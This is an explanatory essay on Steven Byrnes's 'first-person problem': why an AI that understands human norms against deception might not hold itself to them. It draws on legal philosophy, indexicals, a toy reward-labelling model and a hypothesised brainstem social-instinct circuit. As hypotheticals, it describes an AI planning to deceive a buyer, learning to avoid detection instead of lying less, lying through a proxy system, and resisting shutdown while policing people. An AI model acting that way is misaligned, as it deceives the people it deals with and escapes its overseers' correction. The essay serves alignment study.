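# The argument that an AI without human social instincts would not apply human norms to itself

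## The argument and where it comes from

The argument that an AI without human social instincts would not apply human norms to itself comes from AI safety, the field concerned with keeping artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Steven Byrnes (2021) raised the underlying problem in *Research agenda update* and made the argument when a reader asked why there was a problem. He holds that people apply their rules about others to themselves because they are born with certain social drives. An AI will not have these drives unless somebody builds them in, so it could understand human morality very well and have no wish to live by it.

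Suppose Alice sells Bob a car and hides a failing gearbox. An AI that has studied people for long enough can predict that Bob's friends will call this cheating, that they won't accept Alice's excuse that he never asked, and that they would have forgiven her for lying to him about a surprise party. Now suppose the AI has to get Bob to sign a contract. It works out that lying is the easiest way to do this, so it plans a lie. It hasn't misunderstood people, and its grasp of their judgements even helps, since it can tell which lies Bob would forgive and which of his friends would see through this one.

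### Beliefs, wants and two kinds of empathy

A norm is a rule about how one ought to act that a group holds its members to, such as "do not deceive others". The AI in the example knows this norm but does not apply it to itself. Self-application means treating a norm known from others' conduct as a standard for one's own, with some motive to keep it. The AI also has no first-person preference against deceiving ("I do not want to deceive"). A first-person preference is about what one does oneself, rather than what others do or what happens in the world.

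The AI's knowledge of human norms is part of its world model, its learned picture of how the world works, including how people behave and judge one another. Byrnes describes the human version in *My AGI safety research* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any intellectual work people can do). On his account, a learning algorithm in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, builds all of a person's knowledge from scratch. It produces a vast store of unlabelled entries, each recording little more than that one numbered pattern implies another with a certain confidence. An entry about what people think of liars would be one more of these, and an agent could use it to predict indignation just as it uses other entries to predict rain.

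Evolution or programmers build a reward function into a learning agent. This function scores what happens and so shapes what the agent learns to want. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes describes a human reward function that scores pain as bad and eating when hungry as good. He traces every human desire back to it, directly or indirectly, including compassion and the love of justice. The agent also learns from these scores to predict how much reward a situation will bring. This prediction, the learned reward model, can extend to situations the agent has never been in, so a person can dread an operation they have never had.

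An agent's final goals are the things it wants for their own sake, and its instrumental goals are the things it wants only as a means to something else. An AI might well be honest for instrumental reasons. If Bob's friends would find out about the lie and have the AI switched off, the AI will be honest for as long as honesty serves its other goals. Byrnes's argument concerns the motive that would remain if nobody could find out.

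The argument depends on distinguishing two abilities that are both called "empathy". Perspective-taking is working out what another person sees, believes or wants, without necessarily feeling or wanting it too, as a poker player does with an opponent. Affective empathy is feeling something because another person feels it, as when a parent winces at a child's grazed knee. Lying well requires perspective-taking, so an AI with a superhuman capacity for it would be better at lying.

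### From a comment thread to the first-person problem

Byrnes published *Research agenda update* on 6 August 2021. One of its open questions was what he already called the 1st-person problem. In the comments, a reader said they didn't see the difficulty. They thought that if an AI had a good enough model of other people's deception, and then learned that it was quite similar to someone else (Alice, in the reader's example), it would conclude that its own deceptions were bad. The reader asked where this naive reasoning went wrong.

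Byrnes answered that an AI would not contradict itself by thinking it bad for Alice to deceive Bob and good for itself to deceive Bob. He conceded to the reader that an AI that already wanted to follow human norms would take "Alice shouldn't deceive Bob" as at least weak evidence for "I shouldn't deceive Bob". But he did not see how to give an AI that desire without first solving the 1st-person problem.

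Byrnes added that people may not even want an AI to hold everyone to one standard. He thinks an AI should be strongly averse to deceiving anyone, but he would rather it did not care or step in when it sees one bystander deceive another. If a well-behaved AI would judge its own lies and other people's lies differently, then being well-behaved must involve more than treating like cases alike.

The reader tried restating the argument: designers want a guarantee that the AI will learn to put itself in the wrongdoer's place, and although this might happen by default, nobody has an argument that it will. Byrnes went further, saying that an AI that watches Alice deceive Bob might put itself in Alice's place, Bob's, or neither. He held a "pretty strong belief" that by default it would be neither, unless its makers had managed to install human-like social instincts. An AI that put itself in Bob's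 place might learn to avoid being deceived, which would help it protect itself but would not help anyone dealing with it.

The reader suspected that putting oneself in another's place is a convergent instrumental subgoal, meaning something useful for so many different final goals that most capable agents would adopt it whatever they ultimately wanted. The reader recalled that experiments on animals, perhaps crows, had found something like it. Byrnes replied that he meant the narrower operation of going from "it is undesirable for Alice to deceive Bob" to "it is undesirable for me to deceive Bob". A clever crow may understand what another crow is doing without coming to want something different as a result, and Byrnes thought that anything which involves changing one's goals is "almost definitely" not a convergent instrumental subgoal.

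His example was a spider. A person may think it good for spiders to eat flies, and may imagine in some detail what it is like to be a spider hunting a fly, without wanting to eat flies. In this case, perspective-taking and approval together do not produce a first-person preference. The reader accepted this and offered a plainer case. Most AIs would not start wanting ice cream because they had watched a person eat some and enjoy it. The person's pleasure enters the AI's world model as a fact about that person, and the AI's own reward function does not respond to it.

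Both examples are good evidence against the idea that the transfer happens automatically, but they prove less than the pair seem to have concluded. A spider is very unlike a person, whereas the reader's opening intuition was about an AI that finds itself similar to Alice. Ice cream is a matter of taste, and people who enjoy it don't think everyone else ought to. "Do not deceive" is addressed to everyone, and a rule of that kind might influence an agent in a way that a stranger's appetite does not.

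Elsewhere in the same comments, Byrnes described the human case he wanted to explain. He can stand in a room with someone who is cooking and work out what they are trying to do. If he really admires that person, he will automatically start wanting to do those things himself. Nothing gives him a similar desire to do what the spider does. Another reader noted that researchers had found neurons carrying a particular concept in a trained model and had swapped that concept for another, so an AI's concept of itself might not be hard to find either. If so, engineers would have a place to attach a preference, but they would still have to attach it, which fits Byrnes's claim that somebody has to supply that step.

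In early 2022 Byrnes returned to the first-person problem in a series of introductory posts on brain-like AGI, his term for a future AI that learns and thinks by methods similar to the brain's. He asked how to turn labelled examples of other people's conduct, such as a video of Alice deceiving Bob, into an AI's preferences about its own conduct. The problem arises on one of the two routes to safe AI that he considers, in which designers choose the AI's motives directly instead of copying human social instincts. He did not claim to have a solution, and he said that his opinions in that part of the series were the ones he held most lightly. He still left the question open when he revised the text in July 2024.

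### The argument in six steps

Put together from these sources, the argument runs as follows.

1. An agent can know a norm as a fact about people: what they condemn, what they excuse, and how they will react.
2. It is not contradictory for the agent to know this and still favour deceiving people itself.
3. To pass from "people should not deceive" to "I do not want to deceive" is to change what the agent wants, and not only what it believes.
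4. Learning and planning do not by themselves change an agent's final goals.
5. In humans, social instincts make the change.
6. An AI lacks social instincts unless someone builds them in. By default, therefore, it will not apply the norm to itself.

Step 1 needs little defence, and step 2 is a point of logic. An AI that thinks "wrong for Alice, fine for me" has a double standard, but it does not contradict itself, because the two judgements are about different agents. An opponent can accept step 2 and still argue that a reasonable agent would be uncomfortable with the double standard.

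Byrnes gives a philosophical argument for step 3 in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*. A cortex that only learns to predict sensory input ends up with a picture of what is the case. Under Hume's law, no conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises that are solely about what is. Byrnes accepts the law and notes that not everyone does. The law applies even to knowledge of norms, because "people hold that one ought not to deceive" is a claim about what people believe, although it contains an "ought". An anthropologist can record a tribe's customs in this way without intending to adopt them.

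The argument depends most on step 4. On this view, learning corrects an agent's beliefs, and planning finds ways to achieve goals it already has. Byrnes illustrates the point with MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned to play Go, chess and video games by building its own model of each game and planning within it. If its reward function always returns zero, he writes, it will produce random outputs forever and "won't start fighting for justice". This is a thought experiment, but its result is hardly in doubt. It shows only that an agent with no reward at all acquires no goals, moral or otherwise. An AI that does get rewards, many of them through interacting with people, might come to value honesty in the process, and the MuZero example is no evidence about that. Step 4 also relies on goal preservation, the supposed tendency of a planning agent to keep its current final goals because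 changing them would make those goals less likely to be met. Not everyone agrees that real agents work this way.

Step 5 is a claim about brains. In the thirteenth part of the series, *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes places the social instincts in genetically specified circuitry in the hypothalamus and brainstem, old structures deep in the brain that also govern hunger and pain. As evidence, he cites small groups of cells that neuroscientists have found in the rodent hypothalamus, some of which control aggression and others parenting and sociability. He fully expects the same of humans. The instincts need not be kind. The quick, involuntary responses to other people that he calls "transient empathetic simulations" have little to do with empathy in the everyday sense, and he finds them in antisocial as well as prosocial emotions. One instinct that bears directly on norms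 is what Byrnes calls Approval Reward, the pleasure or pain of being well or badly thought of.

How the circuitry recognises its cue is much less clear. Suppose a person is pleased to hear from Jun that Xiu finds them cute. According to *My AGI safety research*, the news exists in the cortex only as activity among unlabelled entries learned during the person's lifetime. The genes cannot have specified in advance which entries would stand for Xiu. Yet the right activity sets off the right instinct, so some mechanism must connect them, and Byrnes has urged researchers to find out what it is. Step 5 therefore asserts that a mechanism exists and does a certain job, but how it works is still an open question.

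Step 6 follows from how a machine gets its reward function. The source code of a brain-like AGI would have a slot for a reward function, and the programmers could put anything they liked into it. Evolution shaped the human reward function over millions of years of life in groups. If the programmers choose the wrong one for the AGI, Byrnes expects it to be callously indifferent to human welfare, and he says nobody yet knows what the right one would be.

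### How strong the conclusion is

The claim that "an AI would not apply human norms to itself" can mean three different things, so people who discuss the argument can easily misunderstand each other.

The weakest claim is that self-application can fail, meaning that an agent could know a norm and be unmoved by it. Steps 1 to 3 are enough to support this. Denying it would take an unusual theory of morality, on which nobody can truly understand that deception is wrong without being moved to avoid it. A stronger claim is that self-application fails by default, so that an AI which learns about people and pursues its goals will not come to hold itself to their norms unless its makers do something to cause this. This claim also needs steps 4 to 6. A still stronger claim is that self-application almost always fails, even in AIs whose makers have tried to produce it.

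Byrnes claims that an AI would "by default" fail to apply human norms to itself. He makes an exception for an AI with human-like social instincts, which would make little sense if he thought the failure nearly inescapable. His "almost definitely" is about step 4, the premise that agents do not change their goals as a means to other things, so applying it to the conclusion would overstate his confidence. He also considers ways to give an AI first-person preferences without copying human instincts, such as letting it act and labelling its actions as good or bad. He finds that method frightening, partly because the AI may learn to avoid getting caught instead of learning to avoid lying, but he does not dismiss it as useless.

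So a counterexample would be an AI that came to hold itself to human norms without anyone trying to make it do so, which rules out an AI trained to follow them. But it is hard to say what counts as trying. A large language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, first learns by predicting enormous quantities of human writing, which is full of people applying norms to themselves. Its makers may in this way have given it a tendency to do the same without designing any instinct.

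Byrnes treats language models as a separate case. He argues that they owe their abilities overwhelmingly to imitation, while brain-like AGI, like other agents that learn from reward, belongs to a profoundly different class of algorithm, so good behaviour in language models is no guide to how brain-like AGI would behave. He means the argument to apply to an agent that builds its own picture of the world and uses it to plan how to get what its reward function has trained it to want. How far the argument applies to a language model depends on how far that model has become such an agent.

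## What it takes to turn a rule about others into a rule for oneself

The AI that plans to lie to Bob can state the norm against deception as well as anyone. If steps 1 to 3 of the argument are right, it could keep stating the norm for years without ever wanting to follow it. Those steps conflate two changes that can happen separately. The AI would have to accept the norm rather than only report it, and it would have to recognise that the norm applies to itself.

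### Reporting a norm and accepting it

A lawyer can describe a country's law without thinking that anyone ought to obey it, and legal philosophers have worked hard to explain how. Their usual starting point is H. L. A. Hart's *The Concept of Law* (1961). According to Carpentier's *Legal Statements*, Hart held that every social rule has an external and an internal aspect. The external aspect is what anyone can observe: people mostly behave in a certain way, and face pressure or punishment when they don't. The internal aspect is that members of the group accept the rule, guide their own conduct by it and criticise people who break it.

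Someone who takes the internal point of view treats the rule as a reason for their own action. Pomona College's *Hart’s Criticisms of Austin and the Realists* gives the example of a driver who stops at a stop sign because the sign says to. A driver who took the external point of view might stop only where the police were likely to be watching.

On Hart's account, an outsider can understand the point of a norm without being moved by it. Hart's readers call a statement about a rule "radical external" if it describes only how people behave and what tends to happen to rule-breakers. The "bad man" imagined by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes cares only about this kind of statement, because he wants to know what will happen to him if he breaks the law. A "moderate external" statement describes people as accepting the rule and holding each other to it. The AI in Bob's case can make both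 kinds of statement, since it can predict that Bob's friends will be angry and also explain that they are angry because they think Alice did wrong.

Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher who built on Hart's work, noticed that people also give each other advice from points of view they don't share. Suppose a meat-eater warns a vegetarian friend, "You ought not to eat that dish, it has meat in it." The friend can act on this advice directly, so it is more than a report of what vegetarians believe, but the meat-eater does not accept the rule behind it. Raz called this a detached statement. *Detached Statements* (McBride, 2017) describes an Orthodox Jew who asks a Catholic friend, an expert in Rabbinical law, what he should do. The Catholic tells him, and both know that the Catholic does not think he really ought to do it.

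A detached statement has the same grammar as a committed one, so readers can't tell them apart by wording alone. An AI that tells a user "you ought to tell your sister the truth" may be in the meat-eater's position, which would not make its advice any worse. First-person statements can also be detached. An undercover police officer in a gang can say "I ought to hand over a share of the takings" and be correct by the gang's rules, yet feel no obligation to the gang. So when an AI says that it should not deceive people, this is weak evidence that it accepts the norm.

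Hart and Raz disagreed about what it takes to accept a norm. Raz held that fully accepting a norm means being morally committed to it, and that a person who goes along with it out of self-interest or personal preference is making an insincere commitment. Hart replied that judges apply the law because that is their institution's settled practice, and he saw nothing insincere about it. Hart's lower bar seems right here, because applying a norm to oneself requires only some motive to keep it, which an AI could have without moral conviction. An AI that kept to honesty because that is how its job is done would meet this bar, but Holmes's bad man, who cares only about avoiding penalties, would not. Some cases are harder to classify, such as a judge who applies the law faithfully but would stop if no longer paid.

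R. M. Hare, an Oxford moral philosopher, required much more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* explains that, on his theory, a moral statement entails an instruction. To agree sincerely that "I ought to tell Bob the truth" is to have an overriding desire to tell him, which becomes an intention if telling him looks possible. Someone who says this without that desire is using "ought" in what Hare called an inverted-commas sense, and means roughly "this is what people say one ought to do". So when an AI without that desire says that deceiving Bob is wrong, it means roughly that people call it wrong.

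The obvious objection is that people often admit they ought to do something and then don't do it. Hare first answered that such people are either psychologically unable to act or are using "ought" in a weakened sense. He later allowed that different things go wrong in different cases. Other philosophers think he was wrong about what "ought" means, and they point to the amoralist, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) describes as an apparently rational and strong-willed person who seems to make moral judgements and is utterly indifferent to them. Hare's theory implies that this person has not made a real moral judgement, while his opponents think the judgement is real but the person has no desire to act on it. The argument about AI is compatible with either view, because both allow that something could predict what people condemn without being moved to avoid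 it.

A more serious challenge to step 3 comes from philosophers who reject the Humean theory of motivation, which holds that a belief never moves anyone to act without a desire. Thomas Nagel, John McDowell and T. M. Scanlon, among others, have argued that a moral belief can move a person by itself. If they are right, an AI that came to believe that deception is wrong would have at least some motive to avoid it, even if no one had given it a separate desire to do so. But the AI in the example believes only that *people think* deception is wrong. These philosophers would still need to explain how it could come to hold the moral belief itself, which, by Hume's law, it cannot deduce from a belief about human opinion alone.

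Accepting a rule for oneself shows in behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when people's moral judgements change, their motives ordinarily change to match. A woman who decides that helping a stranger matters more than keeping a promise will usually stop wanting to keep the promise and start wanting to help. If an AI became convinced that a sales technique it had thought harmless was deceptive, and stopped using it even where nobody could notice, that would be better evidence that it had accepted a rule against deception than anything it said about honesty.

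### Recognising oneself as the one addressed

Accepting a norm is still not enough to act on it. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell them they were making a mess. He kept circling the same counter, and the trail got thicker. Then he realised that he was that shopper, so he stopped and straightened the sack in his own cart.

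Perry accepted the rule against spilling sugar in shops and was trying to enforce it. But he lacked a belief that, he argues, he could express only with the word "I". This word is an indexical, meaning that its reference depends on who says it, or when or where they say it. The belief that *John Perry* was making a mess would explain why he stopped only if he also believed that he was John Perry. A description wouldn't be enough either, because he could believe that the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi was making a mess without realizing that he was that philosopher.

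He then adds mirrors at the ends of the counter. The shopper, pushing his cart along, sees a reflection of his own reflection, takes it for the messy shopper in the next aisle, points, and says "he is making a mess". His belief is true and about the right person, but it makes him speed up. An AI could be in the same position if it read a transcript of one of its own conversations without knowing whose it was. It might correctly identify a lie, condemn the system that told it and recommend supervising that system more closely, without changing its own behavior.

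The same thing can happen with time. Perry describes a professor who has believed all morning that the department meeting starts at noon, but gets up from his desk only when he comes to believe that it starts *now*. An AI could accept that it must never deceive anyone during a negotiation, but fail to notice that a negotiation has begun.

Perry concludes that what a person believes must be distinguished from the state they are in when they believe it. Shoppers who are each ready to say "I am making a mess" in a supermarket have different beliefs, since each belief is about a different person. But they are all in the same state, and that state leads each of them to look in their own cart. Some philosophers have since denied that "I" poses any special problem. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, Perry (2022) maintained that indexicals such as "I" are essential, at least in the sense he originally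 meant. The argument about AI depends only on the weaker claim that an agent must connect a rule with itself before the rule can guide it, and this is hard to dispute.

Perry specifies that *good-hearted* people check their carts. A shopper who enjoyed making a mess would be pleased to find the torn sack in their own cart. The reader who questioned Byrnes in 2021 seems to have overlooked this difference in motive. Learning that it was similar to Alice might help an AI recognise itself as the kind of agent that the norm covers, but it would not make the AI care about the norm.

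David Lewis (1979) extended the point from beliefs to desires in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*. He imagines two gods who know every fact about the world they inhabit. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. Since they already know all the facts about the world, they must lack a different sort of knowledge, which Lewis describes as the ability to ascribe a property to oneself, such as living on the tallest mountain.

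Suppose that the gods find their world very good and want exactly this world and no other, but neither cares which god he is. If one of them did want to be the god with the manna, he would have an additional desire that was not about how the world should be. Lewis concludes that desires, like beliefs, are fundamentally about oneself. To want to be healthy, or to visit Swindon, is to want to have a property that some people in the world have and others lack.

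An AI with no first-person preference is like one of these gods, with truth-telling and lying in place of manna and thunderbolts. It could have learned from people exactly how good or bad every possible state of the world is, and still have no preference about whether it is the honest one or the liar.

The gods only contemplate their world, however, while an AI's choices affect its world. An AI that knew which agent it was and wanted as little deception as possible would count its own lies in the total, so it would have some reason to be honest. But suppose five traders are each about to cheat a customer, and the AI can stop them all by telling one lie. It would lie, because that would leave less deception overall. An AI with a first-person preference against deceiving would have a reason to refuse, and the number of lies it could prevent others from telling wouldn't cancel that reason. The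 two preferences will lead to the same behaviour most of the time, which is part of what makes it hard to tell from outside which one an AI has learned.

### What a video of Alice can teach

Byrnes illustrates the first-person problem with a training method. An AI watches many videos, and people label the moments when someone in them deceives someone else. A part of the AI learns to predict these labels from the AI's thoughts at the time. The designers then freeze that part, put the AI to work, and give a bad score to any plan that activates it. They hope that "I will lie to Bob" will activate it, but during training the label always went with thoughts like "Alice is lying to Bob".

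Suppose that every video is labeled "bad". An AI could learn to object to deception by anyone, including itself. It could learn to object only to deception by other people. Or it could learn to object only to its own deception, which is what Byrnes wants. This last preference fits the labels only if "bad" means "an act of a kind that you must not do". If "bad" is a score for what happens on the screen, an AI that was indifferent to Alice's lie would be getting the answer wrong, and training would push it away from the preference the designers wanted.

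Byrnes thinks it matters enormously whether an AGI dislikes being deceptive itself or dislikes *people* being deceptive. He jokes that he would congratulate someone whose AGI had the first preference, but would urge someone whose AGI had the second to shut it off before it escaped human control and killed everyone. The joke has a serious reason behind it. An AI can fully satisfy a preference against its own deception by doing nothing, but that would not stop people from deceiving each other, which they do every day. An AI that hated this would have a motive to watch people, restrict what they could say, and prevent anyone from switching it off while the lying continued. A weak AI with this preference would be a nuisance, and the danger grows with the AI's ability to act on it.

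An invented example shows how little the labels for human deception determine the score for an AI's own deception. A very simple scorer describes each event by a few features, each of which is 1 if present and 0 if absent, multiplies each feature by a weight, and adds up the results. It learns its weights from two videos. In one, a human deceives somebody, and the correct score is −1. In the other, a human deceives nobody, and the correct score is 0. The AI's own deception never appears in training.

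With two separate features, "deception" and "human", only one pair of weights fits. The honest human has only the "human" feature and must score 0, so the weight on "human" is 0. The deceiving human has both features and must score −1, so the weight on "deception" is −1. The AI's own deception has the "deception" feature but not the "human" feature, so it scores −1, the same as Alice's.

If we add a third feature, "deception by a human", which is present only when both of the others are, the weight on "human" must still be 0. But to fit the videos, the weights on "deception" and "deception by a human" now only have to add up to −1, which they can do in infinitely many ways. If the scorer uses the smallest weights that fit, meaning those whose squares have the lowest sum, each of the two will be −0.5. The AI's own deception has the feature "deception" but not "deception by a human", so it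 will score −0.5.

Finally, if we remove the separate features and leave only "deception by a human", its weight must be −1. The AI's own deception lacks this feature, so it scores 0.

| Features the scorer can use | Smallest weights that fit both videos | Score for the AI's own deception |
|---|---|---|
| "deception", "human" | −1, 0 | −1 |
| "deception", "human", "deception by a human" | −0.5, 0, −0.5 | −0.5 |
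| "deception by a human" | −1 | 0 |

The videos are the same in every row. With all three features, even stranger results are possible if the scorer doesn't prefer small weights. A weight of +1 on "deception" and −2 on "deception by a human" gives both videos the right score, but would make the AI want to deceive. Weights of −2 and +1 also fit, and would make the AI's own lies twice as bad as Alice's. More videos of people wouldn't rule out either solution, because the two features appear together or not at all in every such video. Whether the AI applies the norm to itself depends on how it represents the events and on any tendency it has to prefer one fitting solution over another.

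The first row gives Byrnes's critics some support, because the scorer there penalises the AI's own deception although nobody gave the AI social instincts or labelled anything it did. His "pretty strong belief" that an AI would not by default put itself in anyone else's place therefore can't rest on logic alone, and must partly be a guess about the AI's internal representations. The guess has some plausibility, since planning a lie involves choosing words and predicting their effects, while watching Alice lie involves looking at a face and listening to a voice, and these may have little in common inside the system. However, a concept of deception that also covered companies, spies and camouflaged insects would be more useful for making predictions than one tied to human beings, and it might well cover the AI too. The first row's result also depends on the assumption that the AI comes to want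 what the designers' scores reward, so the designers have already supplied the motive, and only the question of whom it covers is left open.

An obvious way to settle that question is to label something the AI itself does. With all three features included, one example of the AI deceiving somebody, scored −1, forces the weight on "deception" to −1 and the weight on "deception by a human" to 0. Byrnes finds this method frightening because the AI has to act before anyone can label what it did, and some of those actions might be dangerous.

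Byrnes also worries that the labels may teach the AI not to get caught, and the same arithmetic shows how. Suppose the features are "I lied" and "they caught me". When the supervisors catch a lie, they score it −1. When they miss one, they take it for an honest answer and score it 0. The missed lies force the weight on "I lied" to 0, so the weight on "they caught me" has to be −1. These weights fit the labels exactly, but they give no penalty to a lie that nobody will discover. If the supervisors happened to catch every lie in training, the two features would always appear together, and the smallest weights that fit would be −0.5 on each. The AI would then give an undetectable lie a score of −0.5, half the penalty for one that came to light. Byrnes wonders whether an AI that wants both to be honest and not to be caught might be good enough, provided that it is cautious whenever the two motives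 conflict, but he still calls the approach fraught.

Byrnes mentions a few other possibilities, such as using interpretability tools, which read what goes on inside a trained system, to find the AI's concept of itself and attach the preference to it. Developers of language models can also train a model on documents that describe how AIs behave, so that the examples are no longer all about people. Byrnes also expects that research on human social instincts could help, because people manage this step so easily. In his example, a teenager whose friends have all started wearing green lipstick soon wants to wear it too.

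### When the AI's standards should differ from people's

Designers wouldn't want an AI to have the teenager's habit in every case. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives the example of a household robot that watches someone make coffee every morning. The robot should learn that this person wants coffee, without starting to want coffee itself. The example appears in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which Russell wrote with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and other colleagues. Inverse reinforcement learning means working out from someone's behaviour what reward function they are acting on. If the robot adopted that reward function as its own, it would compete with the person for the coffee.

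Hadfield-Menell, Russell and their colleagues proposed instead to treat the situation as a game between a human and a robot. Both score according to the human's reward function, which only the human knows at the start. The robot therefore does best by finding out what the human wants and helping them get it.

A robot that scores its actions by a person's reward function can have a reason to be honest without applying a norm to itself, but that reason depends on whose wishes it serves. If the robot works for Bob, and Bob doesn't want it to lie to him, it has a reason to tell him the truth, except when he would prefer a comforting lie. If it works for Alice, and Alice would be glad to see Bob sign a bad contract, Bob's dislike of being lied to counts only as far as Alice cares about it. A norm against deceiving anyone must therefore have another source.

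Designers want an AI to leave people's tastes to the people who have them and to adopt at least some of their norms, but not exactly as they stand. Bob's friends would forgive a lie about a surprise party, so an AI that held itself to their standards could tell one. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 sets a stricter standard. Many people think it is fine to say they love a present they dislike, but Claude is not supposed to tell even white lies like that. One reason Anthropic gives is that people will need to be able to trust what AIs tell them as the systems become more capable and influential. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI reorganised its public description of how its models should behave around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency.

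In the scorer's terms, the stricter standard for Claude is like the solution with weights of −2 and +1, which makes the AI's lies worse than Alice's. Videos of human conduct are consistent with that solution but give no reason to choose it. Anthropic also separates Claude's rules for itself from goals for the world. It explains that the constitution's few absolute prohibitions restrict what Claude does and are not causes for Claude to promote. For instance, Claude must never help with a bioweapons attack, but the prohibition does not require it to do whatever it takes to prevent one.

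Byrnes wants early AGIs to have first-person preferences. He would like such a system to regard "a bad thing happened, and it's my fault" as much worse than "a bad thing happened", because it would then be cautious and do nothing when in doubt. He grants that there is a good case for humans having fewer of these preferences, since they lead people to compete for credit, dodge blame and excuse themselves for harms they merely allowed.

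An AI that minded only its own lies could set up a second system to lie for it. Byrnes points out that people don't accept this excuse from each other. If he built a robot that robbed a bank, he could not get away with blaming the robot, and he wouldn't believe the excuse himself. For an AI to agree, its idea of "what I did" would have to include, as ours does, the actions of the things it builds and the people it persuades. Designers would have to teach it that as well, and it is not clear what they would label to do so.

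## How human social instincts are thought to supply the step

A child can become ashamed of lying without anyone labelling examples of its lies. In step 5 of the argument, Byrnes attributes this to social instincts. He had been trying since 2019 to work out how such instincts could work, and in 2024 he proposed a first, rough answer, that we get a kind of reward from other people's reactions to us and can also give it to ourselves by imagining those reactions.

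Suppose that Nina, an apprentice at a garage, greatly admires Rosa, the head mechanic, who can't stand people who lie to customers. At first Nina knows this only as a fact about Rosa, much as the AI in Bob's case knows what Bob's friends think of cheats. Ten years later, Nina has her own garage. A customer asks her to replace his gearbox, and she tells him that it only needs new oil, though he would have paid for the replacement and never found out. Byrnes's theory has to explain how Nina went from knowing Rosa's standard to holding herself to it.

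### A reward that depends on other people's feelings

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes proposes a circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem that makes other people's feelings rewarding or painful to us. Any such circuit faces the problem he had raised earlier. The cortex stores what a person knows as unlabelled entries, and the older parts of the brain don't represent things like a garage or a customer.

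The brainstem has crude detectors for faces, voices and ways of walking, much like the ones that make people jump at a scuttling spider. When Rosa walks in and sets off Nina's detectors, the circuit draws Nina's attention away from the state of her own body for a fraction of a second. Nina's cortex has built up concepts of pleasure, stress and pain from her own experience, and whichever of them is active in that moment will be about Rosa. Other cells have learned, from Nina's own pleasures, to turn the concept of pleasure into a signal that the brainstem can use. They now produce the same signal for Rosa's pleasure.

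On this account, the social instincts respond directly only to what other people seem to feel. If Nina works out that Rosa can see an invoice, she is taking Rosa's perspective, but this does not directly trigger these instincts.

The reward also depends on whether Nina regards Rosa as a friend or an enemy, and on how much seems to be at stake in dealing with her. Byrnes identifies the stakes with a brief jump in physiological arousal, the bodily alertness that people feel when something important happens. A simplified version of the proposal multiplies three numbers:

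reward = stakes × friendship × the other person's pleasure

In an example with invented numbers, the stakes range from 0 to 1 and the other two factors from −1 to +1. If Rosa is delighted (+1), Nina sees her as a friend (+1) and the stakes feel high (0.9), Nina gets a reward of 0.9. If a stranger at the bus stop is just as delighted and Nina is mildly friendly to him (+0.5), but the stakes are only 0.1, she gets 0.05. If a rival she hates (−1) is just as delighted and the stakes are as high as with Rosa, Nina gets −0.9, which is painful. Byrnes suspects that friendship and enmity are really two groups of cells that inhibit each other, but the calculation shows how one circuit could produce both compassion and spite.

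In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes divides the circuit's rewards into four kinds, depending on who the other person is and what they are thinking about.

| | They are not thinking about me | They are thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: I want them to be happy | Approval Reward: I want them to think well of me |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: I want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: I want to pick a fight with them |

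Sympathy Reward makes Nina want her customers to be happy, but it would not make her honest, because a soothing lie is often the quickest way to make them happy. Byrnes thinks it would be dangerous as the main motive of a powerful AI, which might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips. He writes in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) that Approval Reward counteracts these effects in people by leading them to respect each other's wishes, adopt the norms of those around them, and care what sort of person they are.

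Byrnes uses timing to explain why a circuit that responds to Rosa's feelings in general would make Nina care so much about Rosa's feelings towards *her*. The detectors fire most strongly when somebody looks Nina in the eye, turns to face her or calls her name. At those moments the other person is nearly always thinking about her, so her strongest rewards and punishments come from feelings she has caused.

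Nobody has found this circuit, and Byrnes presents it as a hypothesis. He calls his background claims about the brain rock-solid, but his account of the particular social instincts "much more new and speculative". A revised version, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), is still subtitled "a sketch". He also points out that compassion and norm-following didn't have to share a circuit, and that the brain could equally well have had two, three or seven circuits instead of one.

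Animal experiments offer only weak support. Byrnes cites a study in which rats freed other rats from restraints, but only rats they felt friendly towards. His circuit would produce this behavior, but he concedes that the rats might simply find a happy squeak rewarding. A more direct test would be to find the brainstem's face detector, trace where its signals go, and study the cells there one group at a time.

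### How Rosa's norm becomes Nina's

Nina scratches a customer's door while moving his car, and tells him before he notices. Rosa overhears and grins at her, and Nina feels a rush of pleasure. The next week, Nina tells another customer that a part is late when in fact she forgot to order it. Rosa catches her eye and looks disappointed, and Nina feels deeply ashamed. So far she has a motive to be honest in front of Rosa, but she might not have one when Rosa is away.

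Byrnes next argues that the reward comes to respond to imagined reactions as well as real ones. He uses the fear of spiders as an example. Evolution could build a detector for a spider in plain view, but not for "there is a spider behind me", because a person can know that only by thinking. Yet people are afraid of spiders they can't see. If the brain punished only the sight of spiders, shutting your eyes would make you feel better, and you would soon learn not to worry about a spider you can't see. Byrnes infers that the reward function itself contains predictors that learn which thoughts go with spiders, and that these thoughts can then set off real punishment.

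He thinks the same happens with people. Somebody you look up to makes a remark that puzzles you, and an hour later you realise it was a compliment. You are suddenly pleased, though only your thoughts have changed. Similarly, Nina can be alone in the office, billing for a repair she never did, when she imagines what Rosa would think. This hurts, though less than Rosa's actual disappointment did.

An imagined smile has only a faint effect, but Nina can imagine one whenever she likes. Byrnes believes almost everyone develops a habit of briefly imagining how others see them, probably thousands of times a day and often without noticing. This is a guess based on everyday experience rather than a count.

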